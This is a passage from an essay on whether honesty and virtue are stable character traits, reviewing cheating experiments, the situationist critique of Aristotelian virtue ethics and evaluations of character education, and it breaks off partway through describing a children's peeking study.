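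Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the situations. Ten contrasting goals will make anybody look changeable, while ordinary conversations are more alike, so differences between people stand out more. We should therefore be suspicious of any claim that honesty is, say, half character and half situation, because the shares depend on which people and situations a study includes. This applies to the Inquiry's 22 classroom opportunities to cheat as well as to these reports.

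All these figures rely on people's own reports of their honesty, and dishonest people may misreport it. In one of the studies, participants described the previous day in episodes and called themselves "completely honest" in 81% of the episodes they rated. Such reports may be stable partly because the way people like to see themselves is stable.

One of the six studies compared the questionnaire with behaviour. The researchers asked 295 people to rate a poor essay, then told them that its writer had recently lost a cousin, and asked for new ratings that the writer would see. They counted a rise in the ratings as a kind lie. The correlation between trait truthfulness and these lies was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. People with higher truthfulness scores told slightly fewer kind lies once the researchers controlled for another trait, Honesty-Humility, but the two traits together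 explained only 3.5% of the variance in these lies.

Honesty-Humility is one of the six dimensions of HEXACO, a widely used model of personality. It is broader than honesty, since its questionnaire covers sincerity, fairness, avoiding greed, and modesty. It does better at predicting selfish cheating. *Who lies?*, a reanalysis of 16 studies, reports an odds ratio of 0.53, so a step up in Honesty-Humility goes with roughly half the odds of cheating. That would lower an even chance of cheating to about 35%.

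*It's the Situation and Your Disposition* (Markowitz and Levine, 2021) tested whether a general trait of honesty matters more in some situations than in others. The researchers gave 114 students four minutes to solve grids by finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten, and told them each solved grid could earn 25 cents. Half the students shredded their worksheets and then reported a score, so they could safely exaggerate. The others handed their worksheets in.

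Students with a shredder claimed to have solved 2.65 grids on average, and those without one claimed 2.30, a difference small enough to be chance. Students without a shredder had actually solved only 1.80, so they overclaimed too, and the shredder group's higher claims are not clear evidence of cheating. Honesty-Humility was most strongly related to scores in the group that handed in its work, where it correlated at −0.40 with the number of grids *correctly solved*. Among students who could cheat undetected, the correlation was only −0.10. If the trait affected scores through cheating, the correlation should have been stronger in that group. Perhaps the less modest students tried harder, or were better at the puzzle.

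Markowitz and Levine conclude that the effects of personality varied across situations, but their evidence is weak. The interaction between Honesty-Humility and the shredder narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it disappeared when they compared claims with claims. It was also absent from their reanalysis of data from 5,757 people in many laboratories. In that much larger sample, people did claim slightly more when they could get away with it.

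A single task cannot show whether the same people cheat in different situations, so Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, measured dishonesty in 1,916 people on three occasions, up to three years apart, using games in which only the player knows the true outcome. In a well-known version by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting certain numbers. By comparing the reports with how often a fair die gives each number, the researchers estimated that about 39% of people were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as possible. Many of the rest lied but claimed less than the maximum payoff.

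Researchers can estimate consistency in such games without identifying individual liars. Suppose 100 people toss a coin in private and win a bonus for reporting heads. If 70 report heads, about 40 of them are probably willing to lie, because the other 60 should get only about 30 heads by chance. Suppose the same 100 people then play a similar game and again report 70 wins. If the same 40 are willing to lie both times, about 55 people should claim both wins: the 40 liars and 15 honest players who were lucky twice. If lying in one game is unrelated to lying in the other, about 49 should. Researchers can tell these two cases apart in a large sample.

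Thielmann and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model and found strong consistency in most of their comparisons, even though they changed the game, the size of the reward and sometimes the type of reward, so that some participants could lie to earn money and others to avoid tedious work. This is compatible with Hartshorne and May's finding that children behaved fairly consistently on tests of the same kind, although the Max Planck Society's press release, *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), presents it as contradicting earlier research. In the release, Thielmann explains that earlier researchers had compared very different situations, whereas her team deliberately chose similar ones, and she warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another.

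Her results are good evidence that a disposition to lie about a private outcome for a reward can last for years and carry over to a different game. This is what we would expect from Burton's idea that honesty generalizes between similar situations. We can't infer from her results whether the same people would lie to a spouse or keep a lost wallet.

A few researchers have compared cheating in laboratory games with behaviour in ordinary life. Potters and Stoop (2016) deliberately overpaid some participants after a game in which they could cheat. Those who had probably cheated were less likely to report the overpayment. Cohn and Maréchal (2018) found that school pupils who cheated in a coin-tossing game were more likely to misbehave in class, miss school and leave homework undone. These studies link situations that differ more than two laboratory games do, and their results count against the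 view that dishonest habits are entirely separate. But missing school is not a lie, so the second result may reflect a general disregard for rules. A difference between groups of cheaters and non-cheaters also does not reliably predict what one pupil will do.

Laboratory tasks also differ in ways that could hide or exaggerate consistency. *Measuring dishonest behavior* (Gerlach and Teodorescu, 2022) distinguishes tasks by how finely people can adjust the size of a lie, whether researchers can identify individual liars, and how many chances people get to lie. A person who will inflate a score by one point but never claim a win she didn't earn may look dishonest in one task and honest in another, even though her attitude to lying hasn't changed.

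Most experiments also assign people to a situation, whereas in ordinary life people partly choose their own. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021) let participants choose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed them to lie for money. Those who chose that task reported higher scores in it than people randomly assigned to it. If people inclined to cheat also look for places where cheating is easy, a weak disposition could have larger effects over a lifetime than in an experiment.

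## Does the evidence show that people lack virtues?

In the late 1990s two philosophers, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, used findings like these to criticise *virtue ethics*. This theory, many versions of which draw on Aristotle, holds that the right thing to do is what a virtuous person would characteristically do. Harman and Doris argued that most people do not have a virtuous character. *The situationist critique of virtue ethics* (Sreenivasan 2013) distinguishes philosophers who argue this way from the psychological situationists, who ran experiments and made no philosophical claims. We can therefore accept all the psychologists' findings and still ask whether they support the philosophers' conclusion.

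### The argument

The philosopher Christian Miller has reconstructed the first half of the argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both halves. In outline, it goes like this:

1. If most people had virtues such as compassion and honesty, as global traits, then most people would act virtuously across the situations that call for it, even when some minor circumstance made it harder.
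2. Experiments show that most people do not act this way.
3. Therefore, most people do not have these virtues.
4. Aristotelian ethics assumes that virtues are common enough to explain how ordinary people behave.
5. Therefore, Aristotelian ethics relies on a false psychology.

The conclusion in line 3 is about most people. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) writes that people "typically lack character", but he has allowed that a few may be truly virtuous and a few truly vicious. Harman went further and suggested that character may not exist at all, a claim he later qualified. The experiments can't support that claim, because some participants in each one behaved well. But Harman and Doris think the experiments give us positive reason to believe that most people aren't virtuous, not just that nobody has proved they are.

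They set a high standard for virtue because we use judgements of character to predict what someone will do on a particular occasion. Alzola (2012), in *The Possibility of Virtue*, quotes Doris's example of parents hiring a babysitter. The parents want to be confident that he will not harm their children next Tuesday evening, and a good average over the year would not reassure them. Even Epstein conceded that predicting one particular act in one particular situation is "usually hopeless".

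People nevertheless expect honesty in one situation to predict honesty in another. Doris cites a study that asked people how likely it was that the more honest of two individuals in one situation would also be the more honest in the next. They put the chance at about 80%, but with a correlation of 0.23 it is under 60%. Harman attributes such expectations to the *fundamental attribution error*, a tendency to explain what people do by their traits and overlook their circumstances. Psychologists found this error in laboratories, and Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that it is common in everyday life. If he is right, Harman loses his explanation of why we believe in traits that most people lack, but the numbered argument does not depend on that explanation.

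### The experiments

Harman and Doris concentrated on compassion, because psychologists had studied helping far more than other moral behaviour. In a 1972 experiment, Isen and Levin left a dime for some callers in the coin-return slot of a telephone booth in a shopping centre. Each caller leaving the booth then saw a stranger, who worked for the experimenters, drop a folder of papers. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing.

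The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this study had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. A sample of 41 callers is also too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. We can reasonably believe that a good mood makes people more willing to do small favours, but not that finding a coin determines whether five people in six will help.

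The "lady in distress" experiment, which Latané and Rodin published in 1969, involved a more serious need. Participants heard a crash in the next room, then a woman's scream and cries of pain. Seventy percent of those who were alone helped, compared with seven percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

Darley and Batson (1973) studied seminary students who, on their way to give a talk, passed someone who seemed ill. Of those who were not in a hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were. Whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan made no significant difference.

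In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer on a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. In the version that Doris and the Stanford Encyclopedia discuss, 80% of participants continued to at least 270 volts, by which point the victim was screaming and demanding to be let out, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When Milgram described the procedure to other people, they predicted that 1 or 2% would go that far.

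Small changes in the procedure had large effects. Alzola reports that only 21% of participants continued to the highest voltage when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 3% when they could choose the voltage. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one step later.

The table compares an easier and a harder condition in each experiment. For Milgram, it counts participants who stopped before the maximum.

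| Experiment | Easier condition | Harder condition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped papers | 88% (found a dime) | 4% (no dime) | 84 points |
| Lady in distress | 70% (alone) | 7% (with a passive stranger) | 63 points |
| Seminary students | 63% (not in a hurry) | 10% (in a hurry) | 53 points |
| Milgram | 79% (orders by telephone) | 35% (experimenter present) | 44 points |

The experimenters observed each person only once, so they could not see anyone behave inconsistently. But we can infer inconsistency from the difference in helping rates, provided that the people in the two conditions were similar to begin with. If 70% of people would help when alone and only 7% would help beside a passive stranger, then at least 63% would help in the first case and not in the second. And if a compassionate person would go to the woman's aid whatever the stranger did, then no more than about 7% of these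 participants were compassionate.

These experiments don't show whether people keep the same rank order across conditions. The most helpful person in one condition might also be the most helpful in the other, so the results are compatible with the weak general traits that Burton and others found. But they count against virtue in the absolute sense, because so few people behaved well in the harder conditions.

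In a more recent study, Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 CCTV recordings of aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents. This figure can't be compared directly with the laboratory figures, which count people rather than incidents. The recordings showed an average of 16.29 bystanders and 3.76 interveners per incident, so roughly 23% of the bystanders intervened. If each of 16 people independently had a 23% chance of intervening, at least one would do so about 98% of the time.

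A victim on a busy street can therefore reasonably hope for help, even though most bystanders don't give it. Some of them may have held back only because someone else was already helping, so 23% could understate how many were willing. The recordings also can't show what each person would have done alone. They are better evidence about how safe streets are than about how many people are compassionate.

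### Were these fair tests of compassion?

One reply to the argument is that the experiments are flawed and so don't support premise 2. Kristjánsson (2008), in *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, thinks the dime experiment doesn't test anything morally important, since leaving a stranger to pick up her own papers is hardly a moral failing. That seems right, and it is a good reason to give the experiment little weight. But the objection doesn't apply to the experiment in which participants hear a woman screaming in the next room.

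Kristjánsson also lists features of Milgram's procedure that might excuse the participants. They were unprepared, the pace was fast, the experimenter pressed them hard, and each shock was only slightly stronger than the last. These may be good reasons not to blame them much, but they aren't good reasons to reject premise 2, because defenders of virtue since Aristotle have said that virtue is most evident under pressure. Kristjánsson also doubts that every experiment has a fatal flaw. The only such objection he knew of to the seminary study was that nobody had repeated it, and Alzola cites a study of employees in four cultures that supported its result.

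Another reply is that the participants were compassionate, but a competing virtue outweighed their compassion. Perhaps Milgram's participants felt obliged to cooperate with the experimenter, and the seminary students felt obliged to arrive on time for their audience. If so, they were choosing between two real obligations, which is different from not caring about one of them.

This explanation works quite well for the seminary students, who had promised to be somewhere. It is less convincing for Milgram's participants. Their obligation to cooperate was the same when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, yet far fewer of them obeyed to the end. Milgram also saw participants sweat, tremble, stutter and groan, which suggests they didn't think they were doing right. And there is no obvious competing virtue to explain why people who found no dime in the coin slot failed to help a stranger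 pick up papers.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver (2005) offer a better explanation for many of these results, the fear of embarrassment. A participant who hears a scream and sees a calm stranger may worry about looking foolish if he jumps up. Defying Milgram's experimenter means implying to his face that he is doing something terrible. This fear is a fact about the person as well as the situation, so Sabini and Silver reject the idea that "situational forces" alone explain what people do.

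Harman and Doris can accept this, because a fear of embarrassment strong enough to keep someone from helping an injured woman may be a real disposition, but it isn't a virtue. Sabini and Silver agree that morally irrelevant features of a situation influence behavior. They have corrected the explanation of the failures, but they haven't shown that most people are compassionate.

### Honesty by the child's own lights

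A further problem with Hartshorne and May's tests is that a child and an adult may disagree about what counts as cheating. Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the situationists' data but disputes their interpretation. He argues that they ignore how participants understand the situation, count behaviour only marginally relevant to the trait, and disregard virtue theory's concern with responding as one should. On this view, a fair test of honesty must use a situation that both the investigator and the child see as a central case of honesty.

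In the test where children marked their own papers with an answer key, an adult would call it cheating to change a wrong answer and claim the mark. A child would probably agree, because she has to alter her answer with the right one in front of her and hand it in as her own work. Almost all the children who judged the story about Helen called her cheating wrong. So this task seems to pass Sreenivasan's test, though a few children may have told themselves that they had known the answer and were only correcting a slip.

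The dime in the puzzle box is a more doubtful case. An adult who knows that the coin belongs to the examiner's puzzle will call keeping it theft. But a child who found it in her box may have thought that it was left over, or that she could keep whatever she found. If so, a child who kept the dime but didn't change her answers was not being inconsistent, because she thought only changing the answers was dishonest.

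The psychologist William Damon made a similar criticism. According to Kristjánsson, Damon thought children might see some of these tasks as tests of loyalty or helpfulness to their friends. That could explain why a child lets a classmate copy, but not why she changes her own answers or pockets a dime, since neither helps a friend.

Sreenivasan's objection weakens the evidence from the low correlation between stealing and cheating, but it can't explain all the inconsistency. Alzola reports that copying from an answer key correlated at 0.70 with copying from a key on a similar test on a later day, but at only 0.29 with continuing to work on a speed test after the time was up. Both are ways of cheating on a school test, and both seem to be fairly central examples, though a child may think of a few extra seconds as a smaller offence. Researchers could test how much children's own views matter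 by asking them afterwards what they thought each task was about, then recalculating the correlations using only the tasks that each child saw as chances to cheat.

This objection is also hard for virtue ethicists to use, because most of them think that an honest person notices when honesty is at stake. If a child never sees that taking the dime might be stealing, that may be a gap in her honesty as well as an excuse. Doris makes this point about the seminary students, some of whom said later that, in their hurry, they had not seen the situation as calling for a moral decision. He argues that in such cases people's moral perception varies with the situation, just as their behaviour does. So a philosopher who defines virtue as reliably seeing what matters can't avoid the problem by setting behaviour aside.

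Kamtekar and Alzola suggest that honesty may not be a single trait. Cheating takes unfair advantage of a shared system, lying fails to respect the listener, and stealing makes people's possessions insecure. A person could care about one of these wrongs more than the others, so a child who cheats but never steals may have one virtue and lack another. This is plausible, but it partly departs from the ordinary idea of an honest person. It also doesn't explain the 0.29 correlation between two forms of cheating.

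### Can virtue be real but rare?

Many defenders of Aristotle accept that most people lack virtues and deny premise 4. Aristotle never thought most people were virtuous. Kristjánsson points out that Aristotle placed most adults somewhere between *incontinence*, which means knowing what is right but giving in to temptation, and *continence*, which means doing right only by overcoming temptation. A virtuous person does right without this struggle. An Aristotelian should therefore expect most people to fail the experiments, and if anything, their failure shows how badly people need moral education.

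Hartshorne and May's results fit this reply. According to Alzola, about 7% of the children never cheated when they had the opportunity, and less than 4% cheated every time they could. The tests covered a limited range of temptations, so we can't be sure that the 7% were honest in general, but the figure is consistent with there being a small minority of very honest children.

Kristjánsson is more optimistic, and thinks the experiments tend to show that 20–30% of people have robust virtues. His estimate is difficult to reconcile with the harder conditions in the table, where only 4%, 7% and 10% of people helped. Even the 35% who stopped before the end of Milgram's experiment passed only one test. We would need to observe them in many others before concluding that they had a global trait, and the proportion who passed every test could be smaller than 35% but not larger.

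Doris thinks that virtue ethics loses much of its appeal if virtue is this rare. Its supporters have said that a well-brought-up child might become virtuous, or at least come close. They have also used virtues to explain what ordinary people do, but virtues explain very little of that if hardly anyone has them. Supporters could still hold up a few exemplary people for us to imitate, but Doris asks for evidence that this makes anyone behave better.

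Doris gives an example in which relying on one's own character might do harm. A colleague who has long been flirting with a married person invites them to dinner. Someone who trusts their own good character may accept, expecting to resist temptation as Socrates did, while someone who has learned from the experiments will stay at home. Doris advises choosing situations carefully instead of relying on character once we are in them, which seems sensible whether or not virtue exists. An Aristotelian could add that a wise person would also have declined.

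Some of Doris's critics think he makes virtue rare by demanding perfection. Doris cites Aristotle's remark that a good person will never behave viciously. Kristjánsson answers with Howard Curzer's reading of Aristotle, in which a virtuous person can act out of character in at least seven ways and remain virtuous. Curzer (2023) argues that if virtue required perfect thoughts, feelings and actions on every occasion, we could no longer distinguish it from heroic virtue.

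This more forgiving standard is closer to how we judge our friends, since we still call them honest after one lie. But it is hard to combine with the claim that virtue is rare, because the more lapses we allow, the more people count as virtuous. The theory then also makes more predictions about ordinary behaviour, which experiments can test. If a virtuous person could leave an injured woman on the floor because a stranger sat still, it would be unclear what being virtuous meant.

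### Character as a whole

In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, Kamtekar (2004) objects to premise 1. She thinks situationists have tested for isolated dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, such as a disposition to help that works independently of how a person reasons. We shouldn't be surprised that such dispositions explain little of what people do. In traditional virtue ethics, a person's character as a whole explains her actions. It includes her desires, beliefs about the world, goals and values, which may fit together well or badly. In a virtuous person, practical reason has organised these motives so that they support one another. Kamtekar explains inconsistent behaviour as a failure to organise one's motives in this way.

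Kristjánsson's example of a young girl at a bus stop shows why the reasons behind an act matter. She is in tears and asks ten people for 80p to get home, and five give her money. One gives so that others will see him. Another, who can barely support himself, thrusts a £50 note at her. A third feels no compassion but gives on principle. The fourth gives readily and gladly, and the fifth hands over his last pound. A researcher who counted gifts would call all five generous, but Kristjánsson thinks Aristotle would call only the last two generous.

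People who behave equally badly can also differ in their reasons. Milgram described a confident businessman who became a stuttering wreck within 20 minutes and muttered that he wanted it to stop, but obeyed to the end. Another participant, whom Milgram called Bruno Batta, pressed the victim's hand onto the shock plate with complete indifference. Alzola suggests that the businessman was weak-willed, whereas Batta saw nothing wrong with what he was doing. Moral education would therefore have to help the businessman act on values he already had, but change Batta's values.

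However, considering people's reasons lowers the number who count as virtuous more than it raises it. At Kristjánsson's bus stop, three people no longer counted as generous once their reasons were considered. The businessman's distress makes him a better man than Batta, but not a compassionate one by Aristotle's standard. So Kamtekar's account makes virtue ethics a more attractive ideal, but it also gives us more reason to accept that most people lack virtues.

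In the chapter *Character and Consistency*, Doris complains that if even a habit contrary to a trait is no evidence against the trait, it is hard to see what could be. Anyone who wants to give behaviour less weight has to answer this complaint. Kamtekar can, because she expects a fully virtuous person to behave consistently across situations, in a sense close to what Krahé calls coherence. But this kind of consistency can exist without virtue. Suppose Mara wants above all for people to think well of her. She refuses to copy so that her teacher will approve, and lies about her homework so that her father will. Her behaviour makes sense from her point of view, but she isn't honest.

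### What people may have instead of virtues

If most people don't have virtues, they may instead have what Doris calls local traits, which can be as narrow as "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". A person would have many of these traits, some good and some bad, with little to connect them. Doris thinks a full list of someone's local traits would let us predict their behaviour well, though the predictions would not match broad words such as "compassionate". Others think most people have vices such as dishonesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Harman and Doris reject this too, because people in the experiments helped readily when circumstances were favourable.

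Miller thinks most people have *mixed traits*. A mixed trait is global, so it affects behaviour in many kinds of situation, but it is not good enough to be a virtue or bad enough to be a vice. It consists of some morally good dispositions and some morally bad ones. For instance, Mara may care about telling the truth and also be very afraid of disappointing people. She has both dispositions in the classroom, at the card table and at home. The situation determines which one prevails, so she will sometimes be honest and sometimes not.

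Daniel Russell and Nancy Snow, who defend Aristotelian virtue, use Mischel and Shoda's if-then profiles. They suggest that a character trait is a cluster of beliefs, desires, goals and feelings that tend to become active together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who is afraid of rats believes that they carry disease, wants to avoid catching it, and will run away from a rat in the office, in the bedroom or at the pool. If compassion or honesty works in the same way, it could be a global trait even in someone whose behaviour looks erratic.

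The encyclopedia cautions that the profiles are compatible with very narrow traits, so they don't show that most people have global ones. Even if most people do have global traits, the profiles give no reason to think that those traits are virtues. A fear of disappointing people, for example, would also produce a consistent if-then profile. Russell and Snow have therefore shown how virtue could exist in a mind like ours despite inconsistent behaviour, but Harman and Doris could accept the whole model and still deny that most people are virtuous.

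These accounts lead to different predictions about Mara. If her honesty consists of local traits tied to particular settings, knowing why she lied about her homework will help us little in predicting whether she will alter the card score. If she has a mixed trait or a stable if-then profile, knowing why she lied will help us as much with the card game as it did with her mother's broken cup.

The evidence on honesty fits mixed traits somewhat better than the narrowest local ones. Thielmann and colleagues found consistency between different games, which suggests a disposition that extends beyond a single setting. The players in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's study who lied less than they could have may also have had some concern for honesty as well as for money. But Doris could reply that laboratory games are all much alike. Whether traits are mixed or local, we should be slow to call anyone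 simply honest or dishonest. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* observes that if most people lack global traits, our judgements about those traits are unlikely to be accurate, and that Miller's view also raises doubts about their accuracy.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Suppose researchers followed a thousand people through twenty situations that made honesty difficult, and interviewed them after each one. The number of people who were honest every time would show whether virtue is rare or almost non-existent. The interviews would show whether those who cheated had understood that they were cheating, as Sreenivasan asks, and whether they regretted it, as the weak-willed do. The researchers could also use each person's reasons in ten situations to predict their behaviour in the other ten. Successful predictions would favour mixed traits or if-then profiles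 over a large collection of unconnected local traits.

The same study could not show whether someone who was honest 19 times out of 20 has the virtue of honesty. Curzer could say yes, while someone who takes Aristotle's word "never" literally would say no, even if they agreed about everything the person did, thought and felt. Similarly, researchers can measure how often cheating, lying and stealing go together, but not whether we ought to treat them as falling under one virtue when the reasons against them differ.

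Premise 4 also depends on what we want from an ethical theory. If a theory only has to describe the best kind of person, it doesn't matter how few people fit the description. Doris replies that Aristotle said he studied virtue in order to become good, and an ideal that nobody can approach is not much help with that. Alzola, who defends virtue ethics, similarly thinks that a moral theory should ask only for traits that people can develop.

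A moral theory that rests on doubtful psychology can still be better than its competitors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes choosing between theories as a matter of trade-offs, where weak empirical support makes a theory less attractive without necessarily ruling it out. Doris's conclusion is similarly limited. He thinks virtue ethics loses its advantage over theories based on duty or consequences if it can no longer claim to describe people as they are, and that its supporters would then have to show that its ideals make people behave better than rival ideals do.

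## Does character education change behaviour beyond the lesson?

Doris wants defenders of virtue ethics to show that its ideals make people behave better. American schools have attempted something similar for over a century through *character education*, which is teaching that aims to make children honest, kind, self-controlled or otherwise good. Studies of it provide evidence on transfer, which the correlations between tests of honesty could not measure.

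Character education is the closest human counterpart to training a language model. A teacher who gives lessons on honesty hopes that children's other conduct will improve too, just as a developer who fine-tunes a model on a few kinds of good conduct hopes that the rest of its conduct will improve. The developer can check this more easily, by training a copy of the model and comparing it with the original. Researchers can't copy a child, so they have to compare groups of children. Unless they assign children to the groups at random, the groups may have differed before the teaching began.

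Suppose Mara's school spends a year teaching her not to copy in spelling tests. If she then starts keeping an honest score at cards, the lesson has changed her behaviour well beyond spelling tests. Starting to tick "cheating is wrong" on a questionnaire wouldn't show this, because she may have learned only which answer is expected.

### Sunday schools, clubs and progressive schools

In 1918 an anonymous businessman offered $20,000 for the best method of character education in public schools. According to Fairchild, most American school systems required pupils to take part in a character education programme by the end of the 1920s. Hartshorne and May used their tests of deceit to compare children with and without various kinds of moral training.

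Children enrolled in Sunday schools behaved somewhat more honestly than those who were not. Members of clubs that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as other children. Pupils at the study's progressive schools, which favoured active learning over old-fashioned discipline, cheated less than pupils at most of the conventional schools.

Later writers sometimes made these results sound bleaker. Christianity Today's *Reading, Writing, and Right from Wrong* says that Sunday school, the Boy Scouts and character-education classes made no difference to children's honesty at school. That is fair for the clubs, but it contradicts Hartshorne and May's own summary of their Sunday school findings.

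None of the three comparisons can show what the training caused, because families chose it. Parents who sent their children to Sunday school may also have taught them honesty at home. They may also have had more money, and the Inquiry found less deceit among children from better-off homes. Selection could also have hidden a benefit. If parents sent their most troublesome children to clubs to improve them, a club that did some good might still have had members who cheated as much as other children.

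If the progressive schools put less emphasis on marks, their pupils had less to gain by cheating on a test. The same children might have been as tempted as any others to take a dime or cheat in a close game of cards.

Hartshorne and May nevertheless drew some practical conclusions, which Fairchild quotes. They thought that merely urging children to be honest had "no necessary relation to the control of conduct", and that the usual ways of teaching ideals probably did little good and might do some harm. They still wanted schools to teach ideals, but by having teachers study the situations that tempt children, spell out an honest response to each, and give children real opportunities to practise it. Children should also discuss how honesty and dishonesty affect relations between people. Above all, schools should reorganise their daily life so that pupils and teachers regularly acted for the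 common good. This advice was sensible, but they had not tested it.

### Kohlberg and the "bag of virtues"

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops, later used the Inquiry to attack what he called the "bag of virtues" approach, in which educators list admirable traits and try to instil them. He had two main objections. First, people agree that honesty and integrity are good only as long as nobody defines them, since what one person calls integrity another calls stubbornness. Second, Hartshorne and May had found no unified trait of honesty, so teachers were trying to instil a trait that did not exist. Kohlberg's *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* argues that teachers can avoid both indoctrination and relativism only with a philosophically and psychologically sound account of moral development.

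Kohlberg wanted schools to develop children's reasoning instead. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg cared more about a child's reasons than about whether the child thought Heinz should steal. He arranged the reasons in stages, from fear of punishment, through concern for approval and for law, to principles that apply to everybody. Pupils would argue about such dilemmas in class and hear reasons slightly more advanced than their own.

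His second objection goes further than the Inquiry's evidence supports. Burton's reanalysis found a weak general tendency to resist temptation, though this falls short of a virtue. Even if children had no general trait of honesty in 1928, better teaching might have given them one. The comparisons of Sunday schools and clubs don't rule this out, since they were not experiments.

The Inquiry's results are also a problem for Kohlberg's approach, since most of the children who condemned Helen's cheating had cheated themselves. Kohlberg could reply that the story of Helen tested only whether children knew the accepted answer. One child may think Helen was wrong because she might be caught, and another because she was unfair to the few who did not cheat. This is a good reply, but he would still need evidence that children who learn better reasons then cheat less. A more sophisticated answer about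 Heinz does not provide that evidence, because it is still only something a child says.

Beller (1986) criticised Kohlberg's lessons and a rival method, values clarification, for relying on isolated classes. He thought such teaching necessarily left out the emotional and unconscious side of character. A child who can explain why lying is wrong may still be too frightened of her father to admit that she hasn't done her homework.

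### A federal trial of seven programmes

The US government later paid for a much better test of whether schools can improve children's character. The Social and Character Development Research Consortium's *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010) evaluated seven programmes, each at a different site. The programmes' goals included character education, violence prevention, and social and emotional development.

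At each site, researchers randomly assigned 10 to 18 elementary schools either to adopt the programme or to continue what they were already doing. Randomisation removes the main problem with the Sunday-school comparison, because neither parents nor head teachers chose which schools received the programme. According to *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development*, the evaluation covered 84 schools and followed 6,660 students from the start of third grade in autumn 2004 to the end of fifth grade in spring 2007. Every site used the same measures of social and emotional development, behaviour, academic work and perceptions of school climate.

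The programmes led more teachers to say they used activities directed at a character-education goal. Education Week (2010) reports that 68% to 72% did so in the programme schools, compared with 20% to 36% in the control schools. But the consortium found no differences between the two groups of students in any of the four areas. Education Week describes results on 20 indicators that moved from good to bad from one year to the next, with none significant overall. Some scattered results are to be expected even from a programme that has no effect, because on average one in 20 independent comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

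This is strong evidence that adopting one of these programmes did not, on average, make a large difference to students. It is weaker evidence about character education in general, because the control schools were teaching character too. Greta Massetti, an investigator at the Buffalo site, said in On Board's *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (2010) that schools there used common strategies whether or not they were in the study. So the trial compared a packaged programme with ordinary practice, which may have had some effect of its own. Massetti also warned that the findings concern seven specific programmes in very specific contexts, and that such studies need replication.

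The trial also provides little evidence about honesty when nobody is watching. The researchers relied heavily on reports from students, caregivers and teachers, and did not use a covert test such as leaving a dime in a puzzle box. A programme could therefore have made children slightly less likely to steal without the researchers detecting the change.

### Why pooled studies look better

*Meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many studies, are more encouraging. Most of the large ones cover *social and emotional learning*, which overlaps with character education and teaches children to recognise feelings, control impulses and get along with others. *The State of Evidence for Social and Emotional Learning* (Cipriano et al., 2023) combined 424 studies with more than half a million students. Students who took part in the programmes improved in skills, attitudes and behaviour compared with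 students who did not.

An older meta-analysis by Durlak, Weissberg and colleagues (2011) is more informative about transfer because it separated skills from everyday behaviour. It covered 213 programmes and about 270,000 students. The average effect on social and emotional skills was 0.57 standard deviations, which would move a typical child from the middle of the control group to about the 72nd percentile. The average effect on conduct problems was only 0.22, or about the 59th percentile.

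Researchers mostly measured the skills with structured tasks, such as role plays and questionnaires, that resemble the lessons. Conduct problems, such as fighting and disruption, occur in ordinary school life and are further from what the programmes taught. We would expect a smaller effect on conduct if only part of the teaching carried over, but conduct is also harder to measure accurately, and measurement error makes an effect look smaller. In the minority of studies that followed students for at least six months, the effects were 0.26 for skills and 0.14 for conduct problems.

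*Effects of a Social-Emotional and Character Development (SECD) program, Positive Action* (2023) sets out the usual theory behind such programmes. In this theory, lessons improve competencies such as honesty and self-control, which in turn prevent violence and drug use and improve schoolwork. This depends on the competencies carrying over beyond the lesson, so it matters who reports the improvement and which behaviour they report on.

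Self-reports are an especially poor measure of honesty. A child who has just spent a term hearing that honest people are admirable knows which answers will make her look honest, whether or not she has changed. But if the lessons did make her more honest, she might admit to more lies on the questionnaire than she did a year earlier, and the programme would appear to have made her less honest.

Teachers' ratings avoid that problem, but the teacher often knows which children were in the programme and may have taught it herself. She also sees her pupils mostly in the setting where they were taught. The most convincing measure would use the Inquiry's methods again, with an observer who doesn't know which children had the lessons and a temptation the lessons didn't cover.

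The pooled studies and the federal trial do not flatly contradict each other. An average over hundreds of studies includes small trials, trials run by the programme's designers, and trials in which the control children received very little. Successful trials are also more likely to be published. For a head teacher deciding whether to buy a packaged programme, I would trust the federal trial more, because its schools resemble hers and an outside firm did the evaluation. The pooled results are still a good reason to think that some teaching can improve children's behaviour.

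### Can a story make children honest?

In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) observed conduct directly, testing 268 Canadian children aged three to seven, one at a time, in a ten-minute guessing game. Each child sat facing away from a table and tried to identify toys from their sounds, such as a duck's quack. The sound for the third toy was music from a greeting card, so no child could have guessed the toy from it. The experimenter then said she had to fetch a storybook from her car, told the child not to peek, and left for a minute while hidden cameras recorded the child.

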